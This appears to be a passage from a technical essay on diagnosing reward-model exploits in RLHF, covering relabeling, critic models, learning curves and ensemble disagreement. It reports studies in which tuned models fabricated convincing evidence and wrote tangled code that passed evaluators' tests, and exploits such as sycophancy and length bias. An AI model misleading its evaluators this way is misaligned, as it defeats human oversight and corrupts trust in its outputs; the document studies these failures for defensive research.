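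The simplest way to inform a judge is to allow more time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how far hurried judgments can depart from careful ones once a model has been optimized for the hurried ones. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

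The researchers tuned 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with human evaluations was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's evaluations.

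Thirty-five experienced readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 student programmers, with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after tuning. Their approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after tuning, but correctness barely rose. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose sharply. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

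| Task and reward | False positives before tuning | False positives after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs had become harder to judge. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Models rewarded for correctness itself misled people far less often when their outputs were wrong.

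In a held-out test with the same time limits, the rise in approval would have counted as an improvement. Comparing the labels with the answer key reveals the error, and relabeling serves the same purpose when there is no answer key. The reward in the programming task was a fixed rule, so this kind of exploit can occur without a shortage of data. In the reading task, the fault could lie with the reward models, the people whose judgments trained them, or both. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so their experiment can't show how many extra minutes would be enough.

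### Expertise, reference answers and critiques

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), found that more time doesn't help evaluators much if they lack the knowledge to use it. Its reviewers came from the pool that labeled data for ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about fifty minutes on each review and could run code and consult manuals, yet they still missed many bugs. The researchers attributed the missed bugs mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

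The study focused mainly on CriticGPT, a language model trained to write critiques of code. To create bugs with known locations, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. CriticGPT found more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic's critiques also contained invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working with the critic wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the critic produced by itself. A good reference also helps. Raters comparing critiques agreed with each other more when they could read a description of the known bug.

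McAleese and colleagues ran something close to a relabeling test on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". CriticGPT reviewed a large sample, and people re-examined the answers in which it had found a problem. In 24% of those cases, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

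The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so these figures don't show that it quadrupled the number of errors found. If it had flagged a quarter of the data, the confirmed problems would make up 6% of all answers, the same share that second raters found without help. A clean comparison would give a random sample of answers to assisted and unassisted raters. The researchers didn't train a chat model on the corrected labels because they considered it too expensive. They warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding new consistent ones.

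Part of that danger is that the critic may persuade the evaluators. The contractors started with the critic's comments filled in, and they deleted comments more often than they added their own. A critic that habitually faulted long answers could lead them to reverse labels mostly on long answers, which would look exactly like correcting a rater bias. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators record a judgment before reading any critique and by supplying critiques of both responses. They can also plant a few false criticisms and count how many the evaluators accept, to measure how easily the critic sways them.

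*Skywork-Reward-V2* later combined these forms of help. It compared labels from people alone, language models alone, and language models that followed human guidance and retrieved relevant examples. The last set had the highest agreement. The human annotators weren't experts in every kind of math and coding problem, and the researchers considered language models with tools the only practical substitute for expensive specialists. They also found that different language models had their own strong biases.

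### When the raters' working conditions are the suspect

Raters who know enough may still judge differently because of the state they are in while working. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that validate a user's feelings immediately and postpone practical advice. Shared schedules and repeated exposure to distressing material could push many raters in the same direction, so agreement among them would not rule out this bias.

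A small shift could matter. Suppose strained raters produce a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. An overall preference of 50% for that response then becomes 53%, a score difference of 0.12 that optimization can amplify. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such shifts occur in preference rating or how large they are.

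The proposed audit examines language models instead of raters. It would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five responses to each prompt and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much there is relative to practical advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect extra warmth on all prompts if training has simply made a model friendlier, but extra validation mainly on the distressing prompts if strained raters have influenced it.

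A planned pilot would use three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. It would test whether the features are reliable and vary as expected, but not whether the raters' state caused the variation, since a developer might deliberately train a model to be more comforting on distressing prompts. Published evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and direct evidence from preference raters is limited.

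If the developer has rater identities and timestamps, relabeling could test more directly whether strain or fatigue affected the labels. After a rest, raters could rejudge pairs they first saw early or late in a shift. If the pairs were assigned to times at random and only the late labels move away from validation on relabeling, strain or fatigue is a better explanation than lack of knowledge. The remedy would then be shorter shifts or less exposure to distressing content, and paying for specialists might not address the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

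### When experts apply a different standard

Experts who disagree with raters are not always correcting a mistake. A physician may prefer a precise answer with many caveats, while a rater prefers a plain one that a patient could follow. If the developers want answers for patients, the rater's preference may be closer to what they intend.

Instructions strongly influence which standard experts apply. To build a test for reward models that handle images and text, *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) recruited experts in general topics, mathematics and 30 academic subjects, at $250 an hour. Even with these experts, a key improvement came from telling them to concentrate on major errors and omissions. If only the experts in a relabeling test received that instruction, it would account for part of any gap between them and ordinary raters, so both groups need the same written standard.

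The developer can also show the original raters the evidence behind an expert's choice and ask them to judge again. Suppose a rater liked a quotation in a response and then learns that it is fabricated. If the rater now rejects the response, they share the expert's standard and had lacked a fact. If they still prefer it, they apply a different standard, and the developer must decide which standard was intended. Raters should see the evidence without the expert's verdict, because some may otherwise defer to it.

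Some pairs have no right answer. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* repeatedly found pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained people couldn't confidently pick a winner. If evaluators are forced to choose on such pairs, their labels look like corrections, so they need the option of declaring a tie.

### Using a model as the relabeler

Language models are much cheaper than specialists, but they may share the reward model's faults. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, found that the commercial language models they tested chose the sycophantic response far more often than people did. A new reward model trained on those models' labels could be more sycophantic than the old one, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the human labels had been sound.

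Using several judges from the same family doesn't solve this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied automated judges of code quality. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labeled the other 39. All the judges came from one model family, so the study couldn't show whether the faults it found were common to language models or specific to that family.

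If the model's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the simplest form of such a correction, a judge that approves a share $a$ of all responses, a share $t$ of the good ones and a share $f$ of the bad ones implies that the true share of good responses is

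$$\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

The evaluators' error rates have to be measured on the outputs being assessed, because tuning the model can change them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before tuning and 65.1% after it on the same questions. Suppose they would accept 80% of correct answers. A developer who applied the old false-positive rate to the tuned model's wrong answers would estimate that $(65.1-41.0)/(80-41.0)$, or 62%, of them were correct. The version of the method that allows error rates to differ between groups of responses could avoid this mistake, but only with trusted labels for the optimized responses.

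A model judge can reduce the number of trusted human labels needed. In a common approach, the model judges every item, people judge a random subset, and the average difference between their judgments on that subset is used to correct the model's result. With unlimited model judgments and the best weighting, the fractional reduction in human labels equals the square of the correlation between the model's judgments and the human ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 human labels give an estimate as precise as 400 would without the model.

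Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. They studied model evaluation, not the relabeling of preference data, but the same difficulty arises when developers want to relabel the outputs of their strongest model and have no better model to use as a judge.

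### How a noisy reference imitates a shared error

Informed evaluators make mistakes too, and those mistakes can make several reward models appear to share an error when a developer checks them against one reference. If five reward models score a response correctly but the reference overrates it by 1 point, all five will appear to underrate it by 1 point. The developer may then blame the labels they all learned from.

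Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state this precisely. Let $e_j$ be the true error of reward model $j$ on a response, and let $\eta$ be the reference's error. The error that the developer measures is $e_j-\eta$, which contains the same $\eta$ for every model. If $\eta$ averages zero, has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the models' errors, their Proposition 9 gives, for any two models $j$ and $k$,

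$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta,\;e_k-\eta)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)+\tau^2$$

Noise in the reference therefore looks the same as an error shared by all the models. It doesn't affect how much the models disagree, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the differences unchanged.

Their Corollary 10 offers a correction that uses a second reference. The developer measures the models' errors once against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If $e$ is the average error of the reward models and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the errors of the references, then

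$$\mathrm{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\;e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

This requires that the references' errors average zero and be independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. Without independence, the result also includes $\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)-\mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_1)-\mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_2)$. Errors shared only by the references still look like reward model error, but errors they also share with the reward models can cancel out. For example, if both references overrate flattery as much as the reward models do, the developer sees no exploit.

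The correction worked on artificial data that satisfied the conditions, where the true variance was 0.625. As Afrin and Shihab increased the variance of the reference noise from 0 to 1, the estimate from a single reference rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two references stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

Real references gave much less encouraging results. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral, as references to score eight responses to each prompt. On grade-school math problems, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. When at least one response was correct, the two references ranked a correct one first for 73% and 66% of the prompts. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so the references tended slightly towards opposite rankings. If each score were true quality plus unrelated noise, the correlation should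 not be negative. The estimated loss in quality from choosing the wrong response was 4.0 with one reference and 7.3 with the other.

Afrin and Shihab therefore claim support for the correction only on artificial data. They consider it most credible when the two references work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. Math problems allow that combination, but no exact checker exists for flattery or vagueness. For those exploits, the second reference will usually have to be another group of informed people whose likely mistakes differ from the first group's.

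## Learning curves over the amount of preference data

A learning curve helps estimate how much of an exploit would disappear with more preference comparisons. Comparing ordinary raters with informed evaluators estimates rater bias but doesn't show this. To produce the curve, the developer trains the reward model on increasing amounts of the same kind of data and plots an error measure against the number of comparisons. If the error is still falling at the full dataset, at least part of it is estimation error, $\hat\Delta-\Delta_\infty$. Finding out how much requires estimating where the curve would level off, and that estimate is often very uncertain.

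### Drawing the curve

The developer shuffles the training comparisons and trains four reward models, one each on the first 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. Each set contains the smaller ones, so the sets differ only in the labels added. A single shuffle can be unrepresentative, so the developer repeats the procedure with several shuffles and random seeds and plots averages with error bars. Because the sizes double, they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Viering and Loog (2021) point out in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that a linear axis can hide small but real gains.

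The base model has to stay the same at every data size. Tuning settings are harder to hold fixed, because the best ones can depend strongly on the amount of data. Viering and Loog warn that choosing settings once for all sizes distorts the curve. If the settings suit 40,000 comparisons but not 5,000, the model trained on 5,000 does worse than it should, and extra data looks more valuable than it is. It is better to run the same small search for settings at every size.

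Smaller datasets also mean fewer training steps, which could account for part of the difference. Gao and colleagues checked this in their 2022 experiment. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher one.

Training a separate model for every point on the curve takes a lot of compute. You can use less by training one model in a single pass over the data and saving copies along the way, since each copy has seen all the data the earlier ones saw, plus more. This works best with a constant learning rate. If the rate declines during the run, a copy saved halfway through isn't equivalent to a model that finished training on half the data.

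A reward model can have good test accuracy and still have a serious exploit, so the developer should also plot the exploit rate and the average score difference on a fixed set of counterfactual pairs.

Score differences are comparable across sizes only if they are on the same scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure and recommends checking calibration and downstream behavior as well as accuracy. Gao and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale by rescaling each one's scores so that its predicted probabilities best fit a validation set.

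The last measure is the quality of optimized outputs. For each prompt, the developer generates one large pool of responses and selects the one each reward model scores highest. Informed evaluators then judge the selected responses without knowing which reward model was used to select them. Using the same pool for every reward model keeps the amount of optimization constant and avoids a separate reinforcement learning run for each point on the curve.

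### Fitting a floor

The usual formula for a learning curve is a power law with an offset:

$$\text{error}(n)=a\,n^{-b}+c$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $a$ sets the size of the error that data can remove, and $b$ determines how quickly that error shrinks. If $b$ is 0.5, four times the data halves the removable error. The floor, $c$, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

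The sources of error in the floor $c$ depend on who labeled the test pairs. If the original raters did, $c$ includes their random label noise. When they choose the better response 74% of the time, even a perfect reward model will disagree with 26% of their labels. Their bias adds nothing to $c$, because a model that copies the bias agrees with them. If informed evaluators labeled the test pairs, the original raters' bias raises $c$. Limited capacity and inherited bias can raise it in either case.

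On counterfactual pairs, the score difference should approach $\Delta_\infty$. Any gap between this limit and the held-out raters' $\Delta_H$ comes from limited capacity or inherited bias. Repeating the curve with a larger model or a different base model can help separate these two causes.

Some points don't belong in the fit because the power law doesn't hold at every dataset size. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) describes a small-data stage before the power law and a final stage after it, where only irreducible error remains. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Fitting a power law through that initial plateau would distort both $b$ and $c$.

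Some curves don't follow this pattern. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for ordinary classification tasks, challenges an earlier conclusion that the large majority of curves fall smoothly. It used more closely spaced training set sizes and found more cases where extra data made performance worse or where improvement sped up instead of slowing down.

### Two curves that fit the same results

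Suppose a developer has measured the error at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons, using test labels from informed evaluators. Two formulas describe the results about equally well:

$$e_1(n)=0.10+\frac{7}{\sqrt n}\qquad\qquad e_2(n)=0.199\left(\frac{n}{5000}\right)^{-0.187}$$

| Comparisons | Error with a floor of 0.10 ($e_1$) | Error with no floor ($e_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
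| 10,000 | 0.170 | 0.175 |
| 20,000 | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| 40,000 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.107 | 0.074 |

Between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, the curves $e_1$ and $e_2$ differ by less than 0.006, but they imply opposite diagnoses. If $e_1$ is correct, more data would never remove about three-quarters of the error at 40,000 comparisons, and the developer should look for rater bias, limited capacity or inherited bias. If $e_2$ is correct, more data would eventually remove all of the error.

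A test set of 1,000 pairs can't tell them apart. At an error of 0.17, the 95% margin is about 0.023, more than four times the largest gap between the curves. Reducing the margin to 0.005 would take about 22,000 test pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, the developer would need to train on about 300,000 comparisons before the gap exceeded the margin. (Reusing the same test pairs at every size makes the shape of the curve more precise, but if those pairs happen to be unusually hard, the whole curve moves up and takes the estimated floor with it.)

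Viering and Loog recommend testing a fit on dataset sizes left out of it. That is good practice, but it wouldn't help here, because both formulas would correctly predict the result at 40,000 if it were left out.

The exponents don't show whether $e_1$ or $e_2$ is correct either. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can make the fitted exponent less than half its true value. If $e_1$ is correct, this has happened in $e_2$, where the exponent is 0.187 instead of 0.5. But 0.187 is not implausibly small. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for reward models that, apart from a logarithmic factor, shrinks with exponent $s/(s+d)$, where $s$ reflects how smooth and regular the true preferences are and $d$ is the number of features the model uses to represent a response. With $s=2$ and $d=18$, the exponent is 0.1, and doubling the data lowers the bound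 by only about 7%. Real errors can shrink faster than the bound, but the theory gives no reason to reject a slow decline without a floor.

Fitting software will return a single value for $c$ anyway. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the choice of optimizer determines which set the software returns. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, adds that most fitting methods end up near their starting values, so the search has to start from many different points. A better procedure is to fix $c$ at a series of values, such as 0, 0.02 and 0.04, fit $a$ and $b$ for each, and report every value of $c$ that matches the measurements to within their error. If those values range from zero to most of the observed error, the curve can't distinguish scarcity from the other causes.

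### How slowly quality grows without rater bias

Even a precisely measured curve is easy to misread, because progress can be very slow when the labels contain no bias. Gao and colleagues gave an early indication of this using labels from a gold model, which had no rater bias. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. They found clear formulas for the effect of reward model size, but not for the effect of the amount of data.

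Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as picking the best item from a large collection. If the true rewards of the responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ random responses beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, and in their model it gives no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of all responses would suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

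$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When $K$ is the smaller term, more optimization helps. Once the data term is smaller, raising the limit on $K$ doesn't raise the ceiling on the gain, and only more comparisons can. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves growth of the same form, even with random label noise.

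They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model based on Llama 3.3. For each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, they generated 300 pairs of responses, which the gold model labeled. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any number of responses.

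For the smallest reward model, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak gains, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A formula based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and its difference from $\sqrt{\ln M}$ wasn't statistically significant. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the larger models, where it explained 98.9% of the variation for the middle size and 97.2% for the largest.

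In another run, the researchers drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which often mislabeled pairs with similar scores. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same formula still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation, although $\ln M$ now fitted very slightly better for the smallest model. This was random label noise, not rater bias, because the gold model's scores determined the probability of each label.

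Under this formula, the curve is almost flat at realistic dataset sizes. Doubling the dataset from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 3.03 to 3.15, less than 4%. Going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons raises it as much as going from 10,000 to about 280,000. A developer who doubled the data, saw almost no improvement and blamed the raters would be wrong in this experiment, which had no rater bias. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of bias unless its error bars are narrow enough to rule out this slow growth.

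The exact formula may not carry over to ordinary preference data. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. An ordinary dataset of that size might cover several hundred prompts, and the early part of the curve could look quite different. They compared four formulas, none of which levels off, so the experiment can't exclude an eventual ceiling. They also measured overall quality, and a particular exploit could disappear quickly while overall quality improved slowly, or persist despite the improvement.

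### What more human data changed

Large experiments with human labels are rarer. *WorldPM* (2025) reports the largest, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues used votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the winner. They then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on the resulting set of about 15 million comparisons.

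The results depended on the test set. On sets containing polished answers that were wrong, incomplete or off-topic, the loss (a measure of prediction error) fell as a power law with more training data at all three model sizes. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that reward models' weakness on such answers may come from too little training data.

On mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers, model size mattered more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of these tests as the data grew, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. The large model learned from the same votes, so the small model's limited capacity probably caused its flat curve. A developer who had trained only the small model might have blamed the voters.

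On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon leveled off or rose for models of every size. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, but some of the people and language models that labeled the tests favored longer, more elaborate answers. The researchers suspect that this mismatch in style explains the loss curves.

Results with best-of-256 sampling were similar. The answers that the reward models picked became shorter as the data grew. Two benchmarks, both with a language model as judge, gave conflicting results on whether this was an improvement. On Alpaca Eval, where scores rose strongly with length, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million comparisons. On Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, performance kept improving until 10 million. A curve can therefore flatten or worsen because of the judge's own preferences,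 so a developer should check whether the judge favors or penalizes the suspected feature before interpreting the curve.

The same experiment shows that a shortcut can fade with more data. Early in training, the model was right in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but in only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy stayed about the same when voters preferred the longer answer and slowly rose when they preferred the shorter one. Voters somewhat favored longer answers, but the model's choices followed length more closely than theirs did, and this gap narrowed with more data.

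That pattern suggests that the model learned part of its preference for length from the raters and that having too little data exaggerated it. It doesn't prove this, because a model that learns to recognize other qualities will choose the longer answer less often even if its bonus for length stays the same. Testing with counterfactual pairs at each dataset size would show whether the bonus itself shrank.

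Training on forum votes also helped most where other labels were scarce. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on human preference datasets, with and without training them on forum votes first. On a test of well-written but flawed answers, forum training raised accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% when the preference dataset had about 7,000 comparisons, but only from 83.4% to 85.7% when it had about 800,000. We would expect this if much of the error at 7,000 comparisons was estimation error, though the two datasets also differed in content.

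Extrapolating from a learning curve can mislead. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier points would not have predicted.

Which labels are added matters as much as how many. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested this on an early, 16-million-pair version of its dataset. Training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than the starting model, which had been trained only on a small, carefully checked set. When the researchers filtered the data using human checks, language models and reward models together, performance rose steadily as they added more. It improved further when they reversed the labels on pairs that had failed the checks and added those pairs back.

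Curated data from the same sources kept improving a reward model with the same architecture, so the flat curve for uncurated data came from the quality of the data. But the flat curve is not evidence about human raters. The researchers had assigned all the originally human-labeled pairs to the first, smaller stage of curation, so most of the added labels came from other sources, such as language models. Curation also changed both the pairs the model saw and their labels. A developer who wants to isolate rater bias has to relabel the same pairs.

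A smaller experiment kept the amount of curation work closer to constant. Annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and the starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. Before curation, the three sets gave results within 0.6 points of each other, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is unlikely to be. If better-informed labels improve a reward model this much and adding more of the old labels does not, the problem is more likely to be label quality than too little data.

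*Skywork-Reward-V2* also shows why an average benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring the exploit itself. Its 8-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time on a test in which style favors the worse response. An earlier reward model from the same developer, built on the same Llama model with far less data, was right 49.3% of the time. Yet Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that triple spaces raised the scores this newer model gave. Training on tens of millions of pairs had greatly reduced its reliance on common kinds of style without removing a rare exploit.

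### When the exploit grows with more data

The exploit rate sometimes rises as the dataset grows. More labels bring the reward model's score difference closer to the raters' preference, so if the raters favor the feature, a model that started with no preference will favor it in more and more pairs. A steady rise therefore suggests that the model is learning the exploit from the labels.

Sycophancy may be an exploit that comes from biased raters. Shapira and colleagues note that it often increases after preference training and tends to increase with model size, which is consistent with models learning it from people's judgments. But these comparisons don't vary the number of labels while holding everything else fixed, so they are only suggestive.

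A rise can also have causes other than rater bias. Early in training, a reward model may rely on an easy feature that is common among winning responses, as the *WorldPM* models did with length, and rely on it less later. A rise between 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons is therefore weaker evidence of rater bias than one that continues to the largest size. The feature may also accompany something raters want, as jargon can accompany expertise. Its score can then rise with more data even if raters dislike the feature itself. Asking held-out raters about counterfactual pairs distinguishes this case from rater bias.

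A falling exploit rate doesn't prove that the exploit came from too little data, either. Leanings from the base model can also fade with more labels, as they did in the experiments with Llama and Gemma, and switching to a different base model might remove them and cost less than collecting more labels.

### Labels that miss the exploit

A curve can stay flat even when too little data is the only problem, because the added comparisons may include almost no pairs that differ in the exploited feature. Suppose only one pair in 10,000 differs in the suspected feature. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons then has about four relevant pairs. If raters are indifferent to the feature, the score difference estimated from those pairs has a standard error of about 1.0, which is larger than the exploit in the running example. Doubling the dataset adds only about four more relevant pairs, and a million comparisons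 would contain about 100, which still leaves a standard error of 0.2.

The developer therefore needs a second curve, in which the added comparisons come from the optimized language model, whose outputs often have the feature. The developer adds 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons of these outputs to the full original dataset, training a new reward model each time. The same pool of raters should label them under the same instructions. If specialists labeled them instead, or a rule made the feature always lose, a falling exploit rate would no longer be evidence that the original data was too scarce. Each pair should include a response without the feature, because comparing two responses that both have it gives no information about its effect. As a control, the developer trains another set of reward models on the same numbers of additional ordinary comparisons.

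If the exploit shrinks with the new comparisons but not with the ordinary ones, the original data lacked evidence about these outputs. If the exploit persists and the raters preferred outputs with the feature in the new comparisons, either the raters are biased or the feature is a real improvement. If the raters rejected the feature but the reward model still favors it, 2,000 comparisons may have been too few to outweigh the original data, or the problem may be in the reward model or its base model.

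*Skywork-Reward-V2* used a related method to choose its data. After each round of training, the researchers found human-checked pairs that the reward model got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each from a large pool, and had language models label them. This repairs known weaknesses efficiently, but it can't supply examples of an exploit that isn't in the pool. It also makes each batch of data different from the last, so the curve doesn't show what effect more of the original data would have had.

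After retraining, the developer has to optimize the language model again, because it may simply find another exploit. Repeating the cycle of optimizing, collecting labels and retraining should help, according to a calculation by Gao and colleagues. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, $\alpha$ measures the initial gain, and $\beta$ measures how quickly overoptimization erodes it. (This $\beta$ is not the optimization strength used earlier.) If the developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the predicted final score rises by $\beta d\ln k$. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances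 add up, neither of which the researchers tested. Since the gold model supplies the fresh labels, it also assumes unbiased raters. If people overrate flattery, each new round of their labels would favor it again.

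## Measuring ensemble disagreement at the exploited outputs

Measuring ensemble disagreement takes only a handful of training runs on labels the developer already has, whereas a learning curve takes many runs at different dataset sizes and relabeling takes new people. An ensemble is several reward models trained for the same task. If the labels determine how much a feature is worth, the members should score it similarly. If they don't, chance differences between training runs make the scores spread out. High spread on the exploited outputs therefore suggests estimation error. Low spread is ambiguous, because the members may all have learned the same mistake.

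### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable. Only score differences matter in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each member's scores for a prompt can all include an arbitrary constant. Suppose one member scores an ordinary response 1 and an exploited one 2, while another member scores them 4 and 5. Their raw scores differ by 3 points on each response, but their preferences agree, since both score the exploited response 1 point higher.

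Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples from its scores. This removes a constant offset from each model but not offsets that vary by prompt, which Afrin and Shihab show inflate the measured disagreement. It is safer to subtract each model's average score for several ordinary responses to the same prompt from its score for the exploited output. Counterfactual pairs need no extra step, since $\hat\Delta$ is already a difference between two responses to one prompt.

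Ensemble members can also differ in scale. If one member's score differences are all 20% larger than another's, their disagreement grows with the size of the score difference, which is usually large for exploited outputs. Rescaling each member on a validation set, as Gao and colleagues did, removes most of this effect. The ordinary pairs used for comparison should also include some with equally large average score differences.

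### Running the comparison

The ensemble should exclude the reward model used for optimization, because optimization favored outputs that this model overrates. The developer trains new reward models for the ensemble, uses them to score outputs from before and after optimization on the same prompts, and compares how much the models' scores for each output vary in the two sets.

In the running example, the original reward model adds 0.90 for the suspected feature. Suppose five new ensemble members add 0.10, 0.95, 0.40, −0.20 and 0.75, with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.47. If their spread on ordinary pairs is much smaller, the labels do little to determine the reward for this feature, and much of the 0.90 was probably specific to the original model. If the new members instead add 0.84, 0.93, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.04, and whatever produced the 0.90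 affects all of them.

High spread doesn't rule out rater bias. In the first case the average is still 0.40, about two standard errors above zero. We would expect that if the raters had a bias of 0.41 and there were also too few labels to estimate it precisely.

Five members also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Averaging over more prompts only partly fixes this, because the same five models produce all the scores.

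Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how the variance among reward models changes during optimization. They trained five small reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. A larger gold reward model supplied the labels, so there was no rater bias. When they used reinforcement learning to raise the models' average score, the variance almost tripled. When they repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed at random, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. High variance alone may therefore reflect noisy labels across the whole dataset, so the increase from ordinary to exploited outputs is more informative.

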